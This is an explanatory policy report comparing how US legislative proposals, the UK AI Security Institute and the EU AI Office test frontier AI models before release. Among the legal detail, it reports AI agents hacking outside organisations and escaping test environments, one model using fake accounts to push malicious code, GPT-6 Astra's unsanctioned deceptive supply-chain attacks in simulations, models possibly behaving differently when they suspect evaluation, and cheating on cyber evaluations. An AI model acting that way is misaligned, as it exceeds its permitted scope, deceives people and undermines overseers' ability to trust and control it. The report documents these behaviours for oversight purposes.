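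After testing a model, the NSA would share security advice that the developer could disregard. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, calls this a checkpoint without a licensing regime. It adds that the bill does not require developers to wait for the NSA to finish testing before they release a model. A company that released a model without submitting it for testing would get a warning and have seven days to avoid a fine by withdrawing the model and handing it over. If it kept selling the model and paid the minimum fine, it would owe $36.5 million a year, a tenth of the minimum under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The largest developers could easily afford that, although a court could impose more.

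Parts of the July bill are loosely drafted. It would fine a developer for each day that a model is on sale without the NSA's "voluntary security guidance", although the developer's only duty is to provide access. It would also require the NSA to use resources provided under Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump had revoked 18 months earlier.

Warner's second bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it would give a new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, rather than the NSA, access to models at least 45 days before release. It would also require developers to have safety plans and to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

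UK AISI might be able to complete its full sequence of tests in 45 days but not in 21. The bigger change is that the new board would set standards that developers must meet, whereas the July board would only have recommended good practice. Depending on how the board wrote those standards, a company might break the law by releasing a model that did not meet them. The board could then keep a model off the market without a separate power to block it.

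### The House draft and its private auditors

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, want private auditors to do most of the checking. On June 4, 2026, they and two more members from each party released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

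The draft would establish CAISI in law for the first time. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists an authorised budget of $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times what the centre gets now, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. CAISI could also charge fees to auditors and large developers, and pay technical experts more than normal government scales allow. The commerce secretary would appoint its director, so the draft would do little to prevent another removal like Collin Burns's.

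CAISI would evaluate AI systems and write voluntary standards, while "independent verification organizations" licensed by CAISI would carry out the compulsory audits. If an auditor found a potential hazard, the developer would have to report it or face a $1 million penalty, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which also describes industry objections to the "aggressive auditing regime". The auditors would have a difficult standard to apply, because Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) defines acceptable risk mitigation by reference to a model's "anticipated benefits" as well as its dangers.

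Developers would also have to publish a report on each new frontier model, covering its intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. They could publish it on the day of the launch, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, so people outside the company might not have time to read it first.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced one part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, which keeps the draft's independent audits and published reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill would set a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

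*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, notes that the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident fell from 15 days in the draft to 72 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident require no actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, and loss of control over a model. According to the essay, a model that escaped its test environment would probably count. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether the auditors were still independent of the developers.

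*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would not count a model's output as a catastrophic risk if people could get much the same information from a source other than another AI model. A developer could point to a textbook or a website, but could not argue that rival models would produce the same thing, as Anthropic did in June in the dispute over its Fable 5.

Other proposals would have CAISI do the testing itself. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, criticises a framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute objects that the strength of this check would depend on CAISI's capacity, which is limited on its current budget. It also criticises vague terms such as "severe risk",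 noting that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of the incidents it covers.

### September 29, 2026

On September 29, 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass his second bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected.

Cruz told the Senate that he shared the concerns about safety but that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and a solution to what he called a patchwork of state laws, and he warned against legislating hastily during a race with China. His objection about authority has some force because Warner would have placed the board in the Commerce Department, which issued the export order against Anthropic.

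Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat and co-sponsor, argued that companies heading for the largest stock market listings in history could not be expected to put safety ahead of their share price. Unlike Cruz, fellow Republican Hawley used a Washington Post article that day to call for mandatory testing before deployment.

Cruz said he was still working on his own bill with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that those talks had stalled and that the committee would not take up a bill before the November election. Two weeks earlier, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, had summarised a Reuters report on a draft by Senate negotiators. The draft would give companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm,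 and would let the government block unsafe models.

If that was the draft Cruz was discussing, he was considering a stronger power than any reported in the bill he blocked. His remark about judges may explain why, since he might accept a power to block models if officials had to convince a court first. On December 4, after the election, Hashim and colleagues were still describing a Senate bill that would require approval before release.

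Warner promised to keep pushing his bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). He had little time, because any bill that has not passed when a Congress ends in early January lapses and must be reintroduced.

On the day of Cruz's objection, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that companies should set up:

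1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended hacking.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of the others and makes sure that the company acts on them.

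Under the accord, the company runs every layer of checks itself or hires someone to do it. No public body sees the model or the audit, and a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves, though the accord mentions that laws or regulations may make sense later.

The board committee could be useful if it is willing to overrule managers who want to launch. But the first two layers depend on executives listening to their own staff. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

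Two weeks earlier, a coalition of campaign groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, had asked the Senate for something much stricter. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they called on the government to set binding safety standards and make independent audits compulsory. The groups argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose.

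King & Spalding describe a proposal from leading developers for an organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate their own industry under government supervision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly discussed the idea with the developers. Such a body could impose real penalties, unlike the accord, but the industry would still have a large say in the rules.

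### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start". Earlier that month he had called for a slowdown in AI development, though he opposes a general pause. In a November essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", he outlined legislation that would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

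The review periods in Warner's bills count back from a model's release. But a company can use a new model in its own research long before selling it, and a rule that applies only to release would not require it to tell anyone outside. Amodei would make the company wait at that earlier point, when a powerful model could speed up the development of an even more powerful one. The FRONTIER Act also covers internal use, but only requires reports. The power to block training would go further than anything in the four bills compared above, because officials could act before a dangerous model existed.

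David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December ("AI leaders beg"). The term means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable, since rich companies can pay for evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones, and officials who block a training run might be stopping a challenger from catching up.

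However, the wait would apply only to models much stronger than their predecessors, so it would first affect Anthropic and its largest rivals. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's call in September. They may see the same danger, or they may share an interest, as established companies, in keeping others out. The effect on competition would depend largely on whether smaller developers were exempt and who wrote the standards. Sacks had praised the September accord, which lets companies design their own checks and so leaves them more influence over the rules than a statute enforced by officials would.

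### What state law requires instead

States have already passed laws on frontier models, but these rely on disclosure rather than government testing. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2026, *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*). Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

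California and New York require developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. The House draft has similar requirements, which closely follow the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Both states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither state tests the models itself or can hold back a release because of a poor test result.

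California therefore needs some other way to find out whether companies are telling the truth. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study published in November, examines how it could do this. The study defends the law as a response to the dilemma that lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. Under SB 53, companies design their own safeguards because they have most of the expertise. They disclose the evidence for these safeguards, and public bodies then check the claims.

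The checking is less developed. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also highlight early decisions about which companies the law covers, how detailed the published frameworks must be, and how officials sort incident reports.

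Those decisions determine what anyone can check. If a company promises only "appropriate" testing, officials will struggle to show that it broke its promise. An outside evaluator can repeat the test if the company names it and the score at which it will add safeguards. Incident reports also let officials check a company's risk assessment. When a model breaks into an outside database, for example, they can see whether the company had considered that possibility.

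One of the study's contributors has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, which has to file them.

Congress may override the state laws before California learns how well this works. The House draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the suspension could cover three state laws on frontier developers. The Senate negotiators' draft would also override state laws. The coalition that wrote to the Senate instead wants a federal minimum that states can exceed. The House draft copies so many of the states' disclosure duties that developers' paperwork would change little. The states would mainly lose the freedom to add stricter rules, such as a compulsory test before release.

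## The UK AI Security Institute: testing by agreement without a statute

In 2024, British ministers promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. They had not introduced a bill by early December 2026, so UK AISI still needs developers' consent to test their models, much as the American centre does. Even so, it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, and in autumn 2026 it published some of the most worrying test results any government has released.

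### From a taskforce to an institute

Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, with £100 million of initial funding. In June, Sunak told a technology conference in London that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. At the summit, leading developers and a group of governments also agreed that public bodies should help test new models before and after release.

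Nobody wrote these promises into law. Sunak argued at the time that governments should not rush to regulate a technology they did not yet understand, and he wanted the institute to help them understand it first.

The institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). As with the American centre, no statute sets its tasks or protects its head. The department also tries to attract AI companies to Britain, so it has reason to worry if a harsh report annoys one of them.

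The institute hired quickly. *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's running list of its publications, records that the institute hired 23 researchers in its first few months and recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical staff and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to several of the companies whose models it tests. Its technical staff later grew to more than 100.

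The institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year, based on the Associated Press's comparison with the American centre. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Funding matters more for a voluntary body than for a regulator, because companies will accept a voluntary body's tests only if its staff can find things that their own staff miss.

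### What developers hand over and what they get back

When the institute tried to break OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI gave it much more access than customers get. CyberScoop reported that the company supplied unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with the guardrails removed, internal guidance on its safety policies and access to its internal monitoring models.

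In return, companies get help with their own security. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* lists this as one of the work's two purposes, along with informing governments about AI's risks. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that British and American government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on many kinds of forbidden request, and that the company had restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

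By July 2026 the institute had extended its work to the monitors that developers use internally, attacking them to see what they would miss. It has also signed wider research agreements with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026.

Developers can also mention a government test in their launch documents, which reassures customers, and a record of cooperation weakens the case for a law requiring it. It is hard to prove how much the wish to avoid such a law motivates them.

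A body that relies on companies' consent has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. The institute's autumn 2026 reports on OpenAI's models are fairly good evidence against that worry, since they were detailed, public and unflattering, and OpenAI kept supplying models. But outsiders see only the results the institute decides to publish.

### When access came late, in part or not at all

The access that developers promised in 2023 was slow to arrive. The institute announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release, but in April Politico reported that most leading developers had still not given it early access to their newest models. Access improved later that year, though OpenAI supplied only an early version of o1 for joint tests with the American institute that autumn.

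The institute had not finished testing Anthropic's Fable 5 when the model went on sale in June 2026, and it did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before the September launch, as Kelly reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026).

The AI Security Institute can test open-weight models without the developer's agreement. In summer 2026 it found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A developer that refuses access therefore prevents testers from studying its model's abilities only until an open model with similar abilities appears. By then, though, customers and attackers may have been using the closed model for months.

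### A network with no planted way in

The institute measures hacking skill partly with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must attack on its own over many steps. Models were already improving quickly on the institute's hacking tests in spring 2026. The institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking challenges, a type of task that no model could complete before April 2025. The model was also the first to finish The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network.

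The designers of The Last Ones left a weak route for the model to find. They planted no such route in Zero Energy, the harder range that the institute reported on in December. Zero Energy imitates the internal network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months.

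The institute ran three OpenAI models on it, with their cyber safeguards disabled:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No solve | No solve |

An unrelated fault in the institute's equipment ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. Headlines were mostly about GPT-6.2 Astra's single best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

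Twelve successes in a row do not prove that a model always succeeds. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all 12 about one time in 20. The chance of failure hardly matters to an attacker, because someone who can spend $168 can usually afford to try again.

The testers were most struck by how both Astra models got in by forming hypotheses about the network, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. One of OpenAI's criteria for that rating is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

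Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives a full account of the limits:

- A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the testers had intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold.
- The network had automated security controls but no security team, so the test shows nothing about whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access.
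- The range is smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems and no real users. This gives an attacker less to search through but also fewer ways in.
- GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different instructions.

The configuration error is the most serious of these, because gaining a foothold is a large part of a real attack. The next version of the range will test the two stages separately. Other limits, such as the models' lack of internet access, make the result understate what the models can do, and the institute calls it "a floor, not a ceiling".

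Earlier work by the institute supports that caution about ceilings. The institute found that letting an AI agent use more computing power changes its measured ability and how fast the whole field seems to improve. But it also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a tester who misses cheating will overrate a model.

Zero Energy took five months to build, and the institute expected it to stay difficult for some time, but the models solved it the first time anyone used it. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said they "blew through" it. The test could distinguish the two best models only by speed and cost. A testing body needs the staff and money to keep building harder tests, and a legal right to examine models would not help with this.

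### Attacks that nobody asked for

Zero Energy measured how well models carry out attacks when instructed to. In September the institute published tests of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside its instructions.

During a routine cyber evaluation earlier in 2026, AI agents under the UK AI Security Institute's control took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to its incident report. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model was Anthropic's Mythos 5, which used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. Other organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had similar incidents in their own testing. The institute disclosed what had happened, and on October 1 it described the security changes it had made and the work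 that remained. The institute deserves credit for publishing this, but the incident shows that a public tester can itself be a source of danger.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other AI models simulated the whole setting for the September tests, so GPT-6 Astra's actions happened only in generated text and could not affect real targets. The testers asked the model to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers to see what it would attempt without them.

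In UK AI Security Institute simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. Such an attack tampers with software that other people's systems depend on. GPT-6 Astra targeted simulated open-source projects outside the scope of its task and used deception to get its changes accepted. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a complete attack in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did, though on a smaller set of tests (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

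A simple change to the instructions greatly reduced complete attacks. The testers took the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack and told the model plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%), which is still a lot for behaviour that the instructions expressly ruled out.

The model often asked for permission first. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval even after noting that no human had written it. A real company that leaves agents to work overnight could easily create the same situation.

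The main limitation is that GPT-6 Astra may have realised it was in a simulation. If so, it may have made some of the attacks because it knew nobody could get hurt, and the 29.2% would overstate the danger. But a model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than usual. The institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. The real incident does show that the behaviour can occur outside simulations.

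### Whether a finding ever changed a release

The institute tested most of these models before release, but there is little public evidence that the results changed what developers did next.

| Model | Timing of the institute's tests | Main finding | Known effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Before release | Testers could routinely get past the safeguards | None |
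| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Before release, but unfinished at launch | A jailbreak within hours that worked for single questions | None |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Simulations before release | Unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of runs | None |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | No access before launch | None | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | November 10 to 13, before the launch on November 17 | Solved Zero Energy in every run | Tighter safeguards at launch, for reasons that are unclear |

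The last case comes closest. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told the Guardian that the institute had tested a pre-launch version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the company then released the model with tighter safeguards on high-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. This account doesn't show that the test led to the changes. OpenAI had its own reasons to tighten the safeguards, since it had rated the model "Critical" itself, and the institute finished its test only four days before the launch.

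A private tester had more time with the same model and a clearer effect on it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, about three weeks before the launch, and delivered its first findings four days later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, running without OpenAI's separate biological filters, that rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The change affected only one layer of protection, because versions with all safeguards had already refused these requests. Still, the dates suggest that testers who want to change a model need to report while the developer is still adjusting it.

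The institute has most clearly influenced developers' safeguards. For example, it reported vulnerabilities to OpenAI, and its jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its defences. No developer is known to have delayed or cancelled a launch because of the institute's findings, though a private warning could have had that effect without becoming public. But on September 28, when the institute published its account of GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks, the model had already been on sale for several weeks.

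### The White House asks to go first

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the office of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan.

A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared their models with partners, "because they're American companies," and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with British testers having had both Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before release that summer. American agencies may have had access first each time, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

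Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and foreign partners. According to Politico, Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request. The institute's absence from those tests was therefore probably at least partly the US government's decision, although it had looked like a developer's choice when the press reported it on September 9.

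A request to test first is a larger demand than it sounds because it can leave other testers little time before launch. If a developer waits for the American review of up to 30 days to end and then launches, the British testers may get a few days or nothing.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the request and that developers could again give Britain early access, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The administration and the two companies did not immediately comment, and nobody has publicly explained the change. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called the reversal "a big win for the UK". A month later the institute was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, so access had resumed, at least to OpenAI's models.

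It was already obvious that a company could change its mind about voluntary access, but the request showed that the company's home government could also make it do so. Britain had no legal remedy against the company or the government, because neither had broken a binding promise.

A British statute would have helped only in part. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, so a developer that refused would lose that market. But Parliament cannot bind the White House. If a British law conflicted with an American order like June's export controls, a developer would most likely obey the American order and stop selling in Britain. An agreement between the two governments would deal with that problem more directly, for as long as both kept to it.

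### The bill that has not come

Labour won the general election of July 2024 after promising binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which set out the government's legislative plans, repeated the aim but listed no AI bill. In November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a law within the next year would turn the voluntary agreements into legal duties and make the institute an arm's-length body. These changes would have addressed both the companies' freedom to refuse testing and ministers' control over the testers.

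In February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, about four months before the American body dropped "safety" from its own name. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Its work has stayed broader than the new name suggests. It has since published studies of how chatbots persuade people, whether they misinform voters, and why they flatter their users.

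Ministers repeatedly delayed the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had postponed it to align with the Trump administration, and in June that it would wait at least another year while they prepared a broader law that also covered copyright. Without a statute, the institute could still advise developers. In October 2026, it set out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need and offered to work with the industry on them.

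In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. But Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Burnham set out this approach in a November 30 statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

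There is a reasonable case for this order, since the companies that matter most to the institute are American, and the September request suggests that an understanding with Washington may be worth more than a British law that Washington can obstruct. But the G20 works by consensus and includes both the United States and China, so the compact may be vague or late. A British law requiring companies to give the institute access would not conflict with any of the compact's four subjects, and Parliament could pass one during the talks.

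## The EU AI Office: legal power to evaluate models without approving them in advance

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to make developers give its testers access to general-purpose AI models. British ministers promised their own institute the same power but never delivered it. The Commission can also demand that a company take a model off the European market. The Commission's AI Office does this work. It supervises models but does not approve them, so companies don't need anyone's permission to release them.

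The Commission first used its powers within weeks, sending questions to leading developers shortly after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Lawyers disagree about whether the law covers a model that a company is still testing.

### Which models the rules cover

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that puts one on the European market, including American and Chinese ones. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. The Commission's July 2026 statement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, gives examples: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks,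 loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The American review of covered frontier models, by contrast, is limited to hacking skills.

Article 51 of the Act classes a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's reporting order. The European Commission can change the Act's threshold through a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law.

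Under Article 52, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets before they start training, so they may have to give notice months before the model is finished. A company can argue in its notification that its model is an exception. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that this argument must be based on the model's capabilities. The classification stands unless the Commission accepts the argument.

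The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its panel of scientific advisers. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. This power lets the Commission deal with small models that turn out to be dangerous.

### What companies must do themselves

The Act leaves routine testing to the companies. Under Article 55, the provider of a systemic-risk model must:

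- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial (red-team) tests
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
- report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against cyberattacks

The article does not set a minimum score for models or require an outside tester. A company breaks the law if it tests its model badly or ignores the results, but it decides for itself, at least at first, whether the model is safe enough to release.

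The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) summarises. The amendments appear to have left unchanged the articles on classification, notification, evaluation and fines for general-purpose models. They made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. OpenAI, for example, would generally deal with the AI Office over both ChatGPT and the model inside it, rather than with a separate national authority in each country.

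### From a question to a recall

The Commission's least intrusive power is to request information. Under Article 91, it can ask a provider for the documents the Act requires and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The office can do this only if the information it has received is not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. In the second case, it could test the model without first reviewing the company's paperwork.

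The Commission may ask for access through an API (the connection that outside software uses to reach a model) or through "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The article does not mention versions with the safeguards removed, which UK AISI asks for. The quoted phrase probably covers them, but a reluctant company could dispute that.

If the results are bad, the Commission can act under Article 93. It may ask the provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but the clause on withdrawal requires only that this be "necessary and appropriate" and does not mention an evaluation. Read literally, the Commission would need less evidence to remove a model than to ask for better safeguards. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires officials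 to use measures in proportion to the problem.

A provider can also offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make those commitments legally binding. Anthropic's promises of June 2026 did not become legal duties through any comparable American procedure.

The articles describe all of these steps as "requests", but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information or access, or fails to take a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

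Companies have more protection under the EU rules than Anthropic had under the US Commerce Department's export letter. When the Commission requests information or access, it must state the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fine. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These steps make the process slow.

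### One model from training to release

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, 30 times the European threshold, and releases it in Europe three months after training ends. The developer has signed the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that adds detail to the Act.

| Date | What the developer does | What the AI Office learns | What the AI Office can do |
|---|---|---|---|
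| January 5 | Commits to the training run | By January 19, that the model will pass the threshold | Prepare, and propose talks |
| March 1 | Finishes training and starts its tests | Nothing new, unless it asks | Ask questions, though the developer may reply that the Act does not yet apply |
| April 1 | Lets its own staff use the model for their work | Nothing new, unless it asks | The same, with a better argument that the Act applies |
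| June 1 | Releases the model in Europe | The developer's report on risks and safeguards, which the Code requires by this date | Use all of its powers |
| After June 1 | Sells the model | Reports of any serious incidents | Use all of its powers |

The AI Office would know about this model more than four months before customers could use it, which is far more notice than UK AISI can count on. But the Act sets no waiting period after notification, and the developer does not have to wait for a reply from the AI Office, which might not receive the full risk report until launch day.

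Even a quick evaluation would then come too late to inform the launch. The AI Office would have to read the report, consult the Board, write a reasoned request and give the company time to respond. Thorough testing could take another month or more, if British experience is a guide. By then the model might have millions of users, or its weights might be public and impossible to withdraw.

A developer can also release a model outside the EU first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The developer could then argue that the model is not on the European market, so the AI Office has no right to test it. The Commission would have to rely on the developer's voluntary cooperation, as its British counterpart does.

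The AI Office could still influence a release before it happens. Developers know that it can test the model later and fine them, so they have a reason to answer its early questions and address its concerns. This incentive is strongest for companies that expect to sell in Europe for years.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not explain what counts as a good evaluation or an acceptable risk. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of this detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

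By August 2025 the Code's signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the early signatories.

Meta is still bound by Article 55 despite refusing to sign the Code. Until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, a provider may use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show the Commission that it has another adequate way of meeting them. Signing therefore mainly gives a company a known route to compliance. It may also reduce a fine, since the Commission must consider commitments under the Code when setting the amount.

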